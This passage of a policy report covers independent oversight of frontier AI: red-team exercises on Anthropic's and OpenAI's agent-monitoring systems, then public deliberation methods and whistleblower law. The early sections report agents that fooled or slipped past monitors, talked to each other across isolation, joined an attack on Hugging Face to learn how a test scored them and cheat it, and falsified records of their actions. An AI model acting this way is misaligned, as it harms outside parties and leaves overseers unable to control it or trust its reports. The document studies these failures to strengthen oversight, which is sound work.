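Rein found several weaknesses unknown to Anthropic. The monitors missed some agent activity entirely and could be fooled fairly reliably. Anthropic fixed one fault within 24 hours and had patched some others by the time METR announced the exercise. Rein suspected that between five and twenty basic faults remained. If a model were highly misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its makers did not intend, he thought the monitoring would very likely catch at least some of its attacks within days or weeks, but would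 be much less likely to catch any particular attack.

METR thought none of this severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on sabotage risk, partly because the agents were so bad at attacking. Rein asked models to sort 32 ideas for subverting the company's controls into good and bad ones. The best model got 59% right, when guessing would have got about half. A human researcher scored around 90% on a sample of 12. Rein also wrote that much of his confidence in the monitoring depended on agents not knowing how it worked. These reassurances about the agents are the part of the assessment most likely to be out of date, because they describe the agents of early March and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

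Rein's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and a redacted version went to some of his METR colleagues. The public got a short announcement in March and fuller findings in May.

### Two exercises inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control, to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the result. The investigators planned two days on site but spent six, because earlier drafts of their report left questions open and OpenAI agreed to more visits. They took no payment.

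The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, far too many for three people to read closely. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which used roughly $400,000 in computing credits and were often unreliable.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main goal seems to have been to learn how an automated test was scoring them so that they could cheat it. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway to help the group. About 7% of the transcripts contained some false records of what an agent had done, which is a concern for anyone who plans to investigate the next incident by reading transcripts.

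Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had limited the investigation to events between July 7 and July 13. The investigators did not cover earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's response. They could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and the records lacked an estimated 10% of agent activity. A month earlier, METR had listed what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, the list included running all the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour.

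OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. It also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and Wijk and colleagues made some changes in response. They state that they marked every redaction that was important to their conclusions. On the same day, OpenAI released its own 37-page report, which they had not seen beforehand. As a result, the public has an independent account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of why it failed to stop them.

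A separate exercise overlapped with this investigation. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the three weeks, from July 21 to August 11, that Rein spent at OpenAI with Adam Kaufman of Redwood. They could read the company's code, the monitor's instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI, and METR published an account in October. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) adds that they worked on OpenAI's devices and had an escort on site.

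Rein and Kaufman estimated that between 75% and 94% of agent activity from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. The figure for the company's internal coding agents was 99.2%, though one gap had left about a tenth of that eligible activity unmonitored from May to July. OpenAI's staff had already noticed the gap, and they fixed it during the pair's visit. Rein and Kaufman also found that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the monitor. For at least one weakness, they could not tell whether any agent had used it.

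OpenAI had previously reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored. That figure and the outsiders' estimates may cover different activity at different times, but readers of OpenAI's figure could not tell how much it left out.

OpenAI told the pair that it had patched every flaw affecting its live safeguards. METR and Redwood have not checked.

### How to design an embedded assessment

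GovAI's researchers drew on the first Anthropic exercise and the Hugging Face investigation to write a guide to future assessments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before they begin.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
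| How should they gather information? | Systems; staff; documents | All three, with access equal to that of employees who do similar work |
| How long should an assessment last? | Fixed period; flexible period; continuous | Continuous |
| When should it happen? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after set events; unannounced | Ongoing, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
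| What terms should govern it? | Access rights; security; independence; legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
| What should the public learn? | Nothing; that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who should hear serious concerns? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board or a similar body; a government | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government if those fail |

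The recommendation on timing matters most for the evaluators' independence. If the developer decides when to invite them, it can choose a moment when it expects a good result. Regulators in other industries have long avoided this problem by keeping inspectors on site. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and a federal bank regulator keeps examiners permanently at the largest banks.

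Charnock and colleagues propose letting the developer redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. The evaluator would tell readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions. A senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and the company would publish which recommendations it accepted and how it planned to carry them out. The developer would have to answer outsiders in writing, but the same few people would still decide on release.

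Developers have real reasons to hesitate. Visitors may overhear trade secrets, and a court may demand their records, as when one ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that volunteers for scrutiny also takes on risks that a more secretive rival avoids. As safeguards, Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised workspaces, company-owned laptops and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. On-site access can be safer than remote testing because the developer need not send sensitive credentials over the internet.

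They suggest that a contract could let the developer withdraw before the findings come out. That would undo much of the benefit of outside testing, because the developer could invite evaluators in, read a damaging report and keep it from the public.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

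In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun work. The team has six members, who have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive material, but Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that it cannot veto publication of their conclusions.

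The first results came out on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It is useful to have this disagreement in public because a company judging whether its own models have crossed a threshold has an obvious interest in the answer.

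Readers could not check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it described what kinds of evidence were missing. It had done something similar in March, when it read the full version of Anthropic's sabotage report and judged the company's redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). That is a reasonable substitute for publishing the full text when publication would be harmful. But in November Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the narrow one Charnock and colleagues recommend.

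Anthropic has kept its central promise of access and publication, but that first assessment covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, which is not one of the three areas that Charnock and colleagues put first. The company has also engaged SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

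OpenAI gave outsiders access in the two summer exercises, but it announced its wider programme with four organisations only in November. The programme is too new to show whether OpenAI will let those organisations publish unwelcome findings.

### How independent are the evaluators?

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) doubts that any of this restrains Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argues that METR is too close to the company and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that financial audit rules would generally disqualify an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited.

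The best evidence of METR's independence is its record. It has published disagreements with Anthropic at least twice this year, and it refuses payment for its assessments. It also doesn't depend on the companies for its budget, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. But METR acknowledges that developers have given it free access and computing credits, which it uses for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Access to a developer's models is much harder for an evaluator to do without than the developer's money.

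Other evaluators may have stronger ties to developers. Anthropic holds that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it assesses or depend on it financially. Accenture earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers, even if none of them pays for its verdicts. Anthropic concedes that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

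Gyges's strongest argument is about authority. Conflict-of-interest rules could manage the friendships, and METR could hire more people, but neither would stop a developer that hosts evaluators voluntarily from asking them to leave. A public commitment makes that embarrassing, but a company might accept the embarrassment just when outside evaluators matter most. Only a legal duty, such as the yearly audit in Illinois's SB 315, would remove the choice. Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them, and one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October attributed the dismissal to a dispute about communicating with METR.

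### Few experts and ageing results

Very few people can do this work. David Rein took part in both of the three-week monitoring exercises, at two rival companies, within five months. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluation organisations may have to take staff off pre-release testing to embed them. If one small group assesses the whole industry, the industry shares that group's blind spots, which weakens the argument for bringing in outsiders. Accenture's money may increase the number of qualified people, although Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

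Adding evaluators also adds places where secrets can leak. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Keeping the evidence on the developer's machines, as OpenAI did with Rein and Kaufman, limits the damage from such a theft.

Short visits leave much unexamined. The March exercise covered only part of Anthropic's monitoring, and METR's published account mentions no test of whether people reviewed the monitors' alarms promptly. At OpenAI, the Hugging Face investigators needed three times as long as planned for a fairly narrow set of questions. A permanent team can follow up on surprises and test whether a fix works, though people who share an office for a year may become reluctant to criticise each other. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who are not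 embedded review the team's findings from time to time.

Even a permanent team's published findings will be somewhat old. Rein and Kaufman studied OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on July 21, and the public read about it on October 22, after OpenAI had changed the system. METR's November review covered models from July. The delay matters less to the developer, which hears about a fault immediately and can repair it. For everyone else, a three-month-old result does not reliably show whether the current safeguards work, but it can still show how accurately the company had described them.

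## The case for letting the public deliberate

Two engineers could agree, based on reliable results from outside evaluators, on how often GPT-6 Astra's safeguards fail and still disagree about whether to launch it. One might worry more about hospitals that criminals could attack, and the other about hospitals that could use Astra to find their own weaknesses sooner. Their disagreement would be about values, which neither is an expert on.

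Advocates of public deliberation argue that the people who bear a risk should help decide how much of it is acceptable. A patient might miss an operation because a criminal used a chatbot to attack the hospital's computers. Unlike someone who signed up for the chatbot, that patient never chose to use it, and could not have escaped the danger by avoiding AI. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* that a company has a stronger moral reason to share a decision when outsiders are harmed or helped by it, cannot reasonably opt out, and have enough at stake to justify the expense of asking them. They list the safety thresholds for releasing more capable models among the decisions that may qualify.

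Nuclear regulators already treat such thresholds as a public matter. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face. Engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets the goal, but they can't calculate what the goal should be. The commission chose 0.1% after inviting public comment. AI developers don't always set equivalent figures, and when they do, they choose the figures themselves.

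Public involvement might also help rivals trust one another. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, compare the AI race to a stag hunt. The hunters will all eat well if everyone stays in position, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others will leave to chase a hare. On this view, companies and governments would slow down if they could be sure that the others were slowing down too. A company cannot give its rivals that assurance by inviting evaluators to apply its own thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly, independent of developers and governments, to set the pace. The assembly would still need evaluators to check whether anyone was cheating, but no competitor would have written the rules.

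### Why an ordinary poll is not enough

A developer could find out what the public thinks much more cheaply by commissioning a survey. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from this year, in which 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, which may explain much of the range.

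Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. But the voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about, so they have probably not read much about it. Their quick answers to a pollster are weak guidance on how much help with biological weapons a model may offer before its developer must withhold the model.

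### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988 as a way to learn what the public would think if people had the time and a reason to study a question. He now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run several such polls on AI, including one that Meta sponsored in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked.

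1. The organisers turn the subject into specific proposals and write a briefing with arguments for and against each one. An advisory committee checks the briefing. Meta's forum had 38 proposals, including several on whether a chatbot may use a person's past conversations.
2. A polling firm surveys people's opinions and asks who would be willing to take part. YouGov interviewed 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, of whom 5,476 were interested.
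3. The organisers invite most of the volunteers and keep the rest as a control group, whose members fill in the surveys but do not deliberate. They invited 3,974 people and kept 1,502 as controls.
4. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups. They met by video over a weekend, in 166 groups according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet people to talk, stepped in when someone was rude and moved each group through the agenda.
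5. Each group agrees on questions, and a panel of experts with competing views answers them in front of everyone.
6. Participants and controls take the survey again. In the end 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls completed the process.

The participants were not quite a random sample of the public. YouGov recruits from panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys, and about 9% of the people it first interviewed took part. The firm weighted the answers to match each country's mix of age, sex and education, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as enjoying arguments about technology.

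The controls were chosen from among the volunteers, which helps because everyone in both groups was willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. But 74% of the controls finished, compared with 39% of the people invited to deliberate, so the two groups may have differed more at the end than at the start.

### Measuring the effect

People may change their minds for reasons that have nothing to do with the discussions, such as a news story that breaks the same week. The controls indicate how much opinion would have moved anyway. Take an invented example, in which organisers ask whether developers should delay any model that could help an amateur build a weapon. Support rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 41% to 44% among controls. The effect of deliberating is the difference between the two changes:

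(55 − 40) − (44 − 41) = 12 percentage points

An organiser who reported only the 15-point rise would credit the discussions with three points that probably had other causes. Subtracting the controls' change assumes that the participants would have moved as much as the controls did without the event, so it matters who drops out.

The number of participants also limits what a poll can show. If a share p of a random sample of n people gives some answer, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 202 people and an answer near 50%, that is about seven points either way. If 65% of them support a delay, a majority of the public very probably does too, but if only 53% do, it is unclear which side has the majority. The margin is wider for smaller groups, at more than 15 points for 40 participants under the age of 30.

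The margin of error on the hypothetical 12-point effect depends on how consistently people answer. With 202 participants and 273 controls, it would be about eight points if each person's two answers had a fairly strong correlation of 0.6, and nearly 13 points if they had none. Weighting and uneven turnout generally make the real uncertainty larger.

In the 2023 forum, Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 items rated from 0 to 10. Changes in the two groups' ratings differed significantly on 11 items in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance would produce about two per country, so the evidence that deliberation changed Americans' minds is weak. The largest difference was in Brazil, where support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.1 points more among participants than among controls.

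### What Meta asked, and what it did next

Meta calls these events Community Forums. Its first, a 2022 pilot on climate misinformation, involved 257 people in five countries. A later forum on bullying in virtual worlds had more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries. Meta says that forum played a direct role in its decision to offer "mute assist", a tool based on automatic speech detection, to people who build virtual worlds on its Horizon platform.

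In 2023, Meta ran its second forum with Stanford, asking participants what principles should guide the way generative AI deals with its users. Participants wanted to know what data a chatbot was using and to have some control over it. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta credits them with influencing its notifications to users, its approach to chatbot memory and its choice of a more neutral default style for AI agents.

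Meta cites an overwhelming consensus that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know about it. American participants rated that proposal 6.9 out of 10 before deliberating, and their ratings changed no more than the control group's. Meta could have learned much the same thing about Americans from an ordinary survey. Chang and colleagues reply that an opinion people still hold after a weekend of counterarguments is worth more than one nobody has challenged, even if the percentage is identical. That is reasonable, but it makes it harder to say what Meta learned from the exercise.

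Meta used the method in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey in October 2024, with 887 participants. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, with suitable controls, and preferred agents adapted to their own culture. Meta does not name any product it changed as a result.

A forum on AI glasses followed in November 2025. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) found that, among the 319 American participants, support for recording only when the wearer specifically asks rose from 72.5% to 85.5%. According to Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables*, which also covers participants in India, the teams that make the glasses are briefed on the results.

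### The industry-wide forum and the national poll

The same month, 503 people in India and the United States took part in a forum on AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as the forum's joint sponsors, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses if the agent had to get a person's approval before finishing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing.

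The sponsors' published responses are vague. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, the company's key focus areas. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes the findings without naming a product change. The lab's associate director, Alice Siu, has announced a 2026 forum with more companies and a wider range of questions, but no results appear to be public yet.

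In October 2025 the lab also held a deliberative poll on how to regulate AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in a Colorado consumer protection law, with control groups of 273 and 67. The topics included AI in workplaces, health care and housing, and the legal duties of companies that develop or use it. The law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not generative AI, so the results would bear only indirectly on frontier models. The Colorado group was also so small that an answer near 50% has a margin of error of almost 14 points.

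### Public input without deliberation

Other companies have asked the public for its views without running a deliberative poll. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) describes projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, for instance, gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test ways of collecting public input on AI. Google DeepMind's STELA project held discussion groups with underrepresented communities in the United States about the rules a chatbot should follow.

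For *Collective Constitutional AI*, from October 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write an alternative to its constitution, a list of principles it uses in training its models. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes, but did not study a briefing, question experts or talk to one another.

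About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own, and the public put more emphasis on objectivity. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's constitution. The model performed about as well as a comparable one on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models, but it did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole.

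OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Participants did not have to read the document. Each saw between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. One of OpenAI's own models then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

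That 80% partly measures how OpenAI's model interprets OpenAI's rules. The company acknowledges that it trained the model on data about human preferences, which probably influenced the rankings.

Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. It adopted some, mostly where its rules had been ambiguous, and put off or rejected others. It declined for the time being to loosen its rules on erotica for adults and on political messages tailored to particular users, the latter because of the danger of mass persuasion. Erotica came up again when OpenAI planned an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

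Participants had judged each answer separately, without weighing trade-offs such as the freedom of adults against the safety of children. OpenAI lists this as a limitation. Small groups in a deliberative poll discuss this kind of trade-off. The company also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec's order of priority, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all the others.

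### Has anyone asked the public about a release?

People in these exercises have deliberated on how chatbots should talk, what they should remember and when agents should ask permission. These questions concern the design of a product that a company already intends to offer. None of the exercises covered whether a developer should release a frontier model, or what chance of catastrophe would be low enough to accept.

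Meta looks for forum topics that are significant, difficult and broad. It defines a broad topic as one with several possible solutions affecting a whole category of governance, "not just a single product", which would probably rule out a question about a single model. Safety thresholds would easily qualify as broad, since they apply to every model a company makes. Meta could have put them on the agenda of any of its forums on AI.

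The evidence that deliberation works comes from easier questions. Participants have all used a chatbot that got something wrong, and can imagine one remembering their conversations. They have no similar experience of a pandemic caused by an engineered virus, and the experts who brief them would disagree about its probability by a factor of a hundred or more. A weekend of discussion may well produce thoughtful answers anyway, but nobody has tried this with such a question.

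### Is it all for show?

Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, argued in 1969 that consulting citizens without giving them any power was a form of tokenism. Critics of corporate deliberation make a similar complaint, with good reason, because the company controls the agenda. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* says the questions for the joint forum on agents were ones that "the AI industry is considering". Participants can ask the experts any question, but they vote only on the proposals they are given. Anyone who thought the company should not build the product at all would have had no way to vote for that.

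Outside advisers who vet the proposals can remove loaded wording, but they may not be able to add a topic the sponsor dislikes. A better remedy would be to let participants write some of the proposals, as Anthropic did with Polis, or to have an earlier panel of citizens set the agenda.

The briefing material may also steer opinion. Between 2023 and 2025, the Stanford lab asked participants from nine countries whether AI had a positive impact on their lives, surveying the United States twice. The share who thought so rose by 1.1 to 11.8 points after every deliberation, a result that companies selling AI would welcome. The lab reports these increases without subtracting any change among the controls, so readers cannot tell how much of the increase the event caused. In the forum on AI glasses, 20% of American participants agreed that the discussion software sometimes tried to influence their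 group's opinions.

But participants have also turned against things a sponsor might want. Opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and start recording on their own rose from 54.7% to 72.7% among Americans. In 2023, support for using people's past conversations without telling them fell further among participants than among controls in all four countries, although the difference in Germany could easily be due to chance. A briefing written purely as advertising would be very unlikely to have those effects. Organisers could test for subtler steering by giving half the groups a briefing written by the company's critics and comparing the results.

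Better briefings may not make people much better informed about the technology. After the forum on glasses, 79% of Americans could pick out an accurate description of frontier AI, up from 51%, but only 13% could identify what data language models use, barely more than before. This is a serious objection to asking the public whether a safeguard will hold, but a weaker objection to asking how much harm they would accept for a given benefit, as long as somebody explains the probabilities clearly.

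The hardest criticism to answer is that Meta can ignore a forum's results. It decides which findings to act on and writes its own account of what it did. Outsiders cannot know whether it would have added notifications or mute assist without a forum. Meta has responded to some of the criticism. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, the company promised to publish more about how it uses the results and to support independent research on the data, while the lab would hold calls to update past participants. Meta can still ignore a recommendation, but these steps make it easier to notice when it does.

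### How much power to hand over

Ovadya and colleagues respond to the charge of tokenism with a scale called the Democracy Levels. It distinguishes exercises that only inform a company from those that remove a decision from the company's control. The right-hand column below applies each level to thresholds for releasing a model.

| Level | What the public process does | What it could mean for a release threshold |
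|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the company decides alone | Executives set the threshold |
| L1 | Informs the company when it chooses to ask | A panel recommends a threshold, and executives make of it what they like |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision, which stands unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance | The panel's threshold applies unless the chief executive rejects it on one of the agreed grounds |
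| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The chief executive has no veto |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a set condition occurs | A new panel meets each time a model reaches a dangerous capability |
| L5 | Also controls when and how such processes take place | Public bodies decide when to reopen the threshold |

Ovadya and colleagues rate both Meta's forums and Anthropic's constitution project as L1. Two of the paper's contributors worked for Meta, so hostility to the company is unlikely to explain the low rating. Ovadya and colleagues add that Anthropic's project could have reached L2 if the company had set its criteria for accepting or rejecting the public's principles beforehand. OpenAI's survey also belongs at L1, since its reviewers could reject any proposal for reasons they decided on at the time.

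Meta has gone further in content moderation, where its Oversight Board makes binding decisions on individual posts. This counts as L4, although the board is not a representative sample of any population. A company can evidently bind itself to outsiders' decisions when it wants to.

A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company could bind itself to a bad decision if the participants were unrepresentative, badly informed or open to manipulation. Because billions of dollars would depend on a threshold, lobbyists would certainly try to influence the participants. Participants also go home when the event ends, and nobody can dismiss them if their threshold proves disastrous.

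L2 looks like the best fit for release thresholds. The public would say how much risk it accepts, evaluators would measure whether a model stays within that limit, and the chief executive would still decide on each release and answer for it. To exceed the limit, the executive would have to invoke one of the agreed grounds, ideally in public.

### Deliberation that changed decisions

Public deliberation has influenced large investments. Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies in Texas held deliberative polls of their customers, when state regulators wanted them to consult the public on their plans. On average, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, and the results helped persuade the companies and the state to invest in wind power.

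South Korea offers a closer parallel to a release decision. In 2017 its government suspended construction of two nuclear reactors and asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to finish them. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned against the reactors but promised to respect the result. The panel voted 59.5% to 40.5% to resume construction, and the government did. No AI company has made a similar promise to follow a citizen panel's decision.

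The South Korean process took about three months. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it told the public that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities. A company racing its competitors will not wait for a new citizens' panel before each launch. Ovadya and colleagues concede that democratic processes can be very slow but think investment in better methods could speed them up. Setting thresholds in advance would avoid most of the delay. A panel could meet once a year, and executives could apply its thresholds to whatever model came next.

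AI might also speed up deliberation. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Prabhu (2026) tested AI agents that deliberate on behalf of individual people. In principle, such agents could consider confidential evidence that a company would never show to hundreds of strangers. In a study of 746 people, participants preferred being represented by agents to giving their views to a single AI model, although most would rather have taken part themselves. Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to be wordier or less cooperative. People who knew how to instruct an agent well would therefore have more influence, even though the method is supposed to treat everyone equally.

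A company would also have to decide which public to ask. In Meta's forums on AI, 89% of Nigerian participants in 2024 thought after deliberating that AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 47% of American participants a year later. Indian participants were more willing than Americans to let governments decide how people may use AI glasses in public. Developers usually release a frontier model in many countries, and cyberattacks can cross any border, so if one country's citizens chose a limit, the risks it allowed would also reach people who had no say in it.

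## The case for protecting staff who raise concerns

Citizens' panels and outside evaluators depend on what a company agrees to show them, but its engineers see the work as it happens, including when a team skips a test to meet a launch date or switches off a monitor because it slows everything down. Advocates of protecting staff want those engineers to be able to tell someone with the power to act, without losing their jobs or shares.

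Governments have their own reason to protect staff who raise concerns, because they know little about what happens inside AI companies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, analysing an early version of the state's AI safety law, noted that the models are opaque and that regulators do little to oversee their development. It concluded that experts who warn about the models clearly need stronger protection.

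Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, but many dangers of frontier AI break no law. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw July's break-in at Hugging Face and warned a government body beforehand. They think it is unclear whether any law would have protected that person. A federal statute covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees. Most state laws require a legal violation, though New York's does not. An engineer in a state that requires a violation would have to work out which statute a danger violates before safely reporting it, and engineers are not trained to do that.

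### One concern, followed through a channel

Suppose that ten days before a launch, an engineer discovers that colleagues used an earlier version of the model to test whether it could help someone make biological weapons. Later training has made the model much better at chemistry. Her manager tells her that the results would hardly change and that there is no time to repeat the tests.

An employee with a safety concern needs a way to report it other than through her manager, such as a safety officer, the legal department or a hotline run by an outside firm. Whoever receives the report should log the date, so nobody can claim later that it never arrived. The European Union's whistleblower directive gives a company seven days to acknowledge a report.

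If an employee is afraid to give her name, the hotline can issue her a case number and a password so that investigators can send her questions without learning who she is. This protects her identity less well on a team of five, where only one or two people could have noticed the problem. In that case, she may do better to give her name to a single investigator who must keep it secret, since the investigator can then ask her much more.

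The investigator should be someone who doesn't report to her manager and whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch. The investigator gets the test records and can ask a biologist whether the old results still hold. California's law, SB 53, deals with one obvious conflict of interest. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, large developers must share staff disclosures with their officers and directors at least every quarter, but they don't have to share a disclosure with an officer or director accused in it.

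The engineer also needs to hear what the investigator found, partly because she is most likely to spot a mistake in the findings. SB 53 requires monthly updates, which may suit an inquiry into accounting fraud, but her launch is ten days away. A channel meant to affect releases needs a faster rule. For example, any open concern about the evidence could automatically go into the papers the chief executive reads before deciding.

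If the investigator sides with her manager, she can appeal to an independent director or a board committee, who can put the question to the chief executive. If the board ignores her too, or there is no time, she can go to a regulator, which in California is the attorney general. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the attorney general's office has announced plans to hire an AI expert. Without one, the office would have trouble telling whether an out-of-date chemistry test matters. Ganz and Koch also argue that companies improve their internal procedures when regulators take whistleblowing seriously.

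The engineer never gets a veto. The chief executive can read her objection, decide the old results are good enough and launch on schedule, but can't claim afterwards that nobody mentioned the problem.

### What the law covers

The California Legislature's *SB 53* took effect in January 2026 and lets employees who sue successfully under its whistleblower rules recover legal fees. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee who reports a breach of its own requirements, such as the duty to publish a safety framework. If a catastrophic risk breaks no law, it protects only a "covered employee" who reports it, meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to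 get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to make it do so and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The feared harm also has to be very large. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including a model giving expert-level help with weapons or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An employee who fears that a chatbot is encouraging a few vulnerable teenagers to hurt themselves would have to rely on another law.

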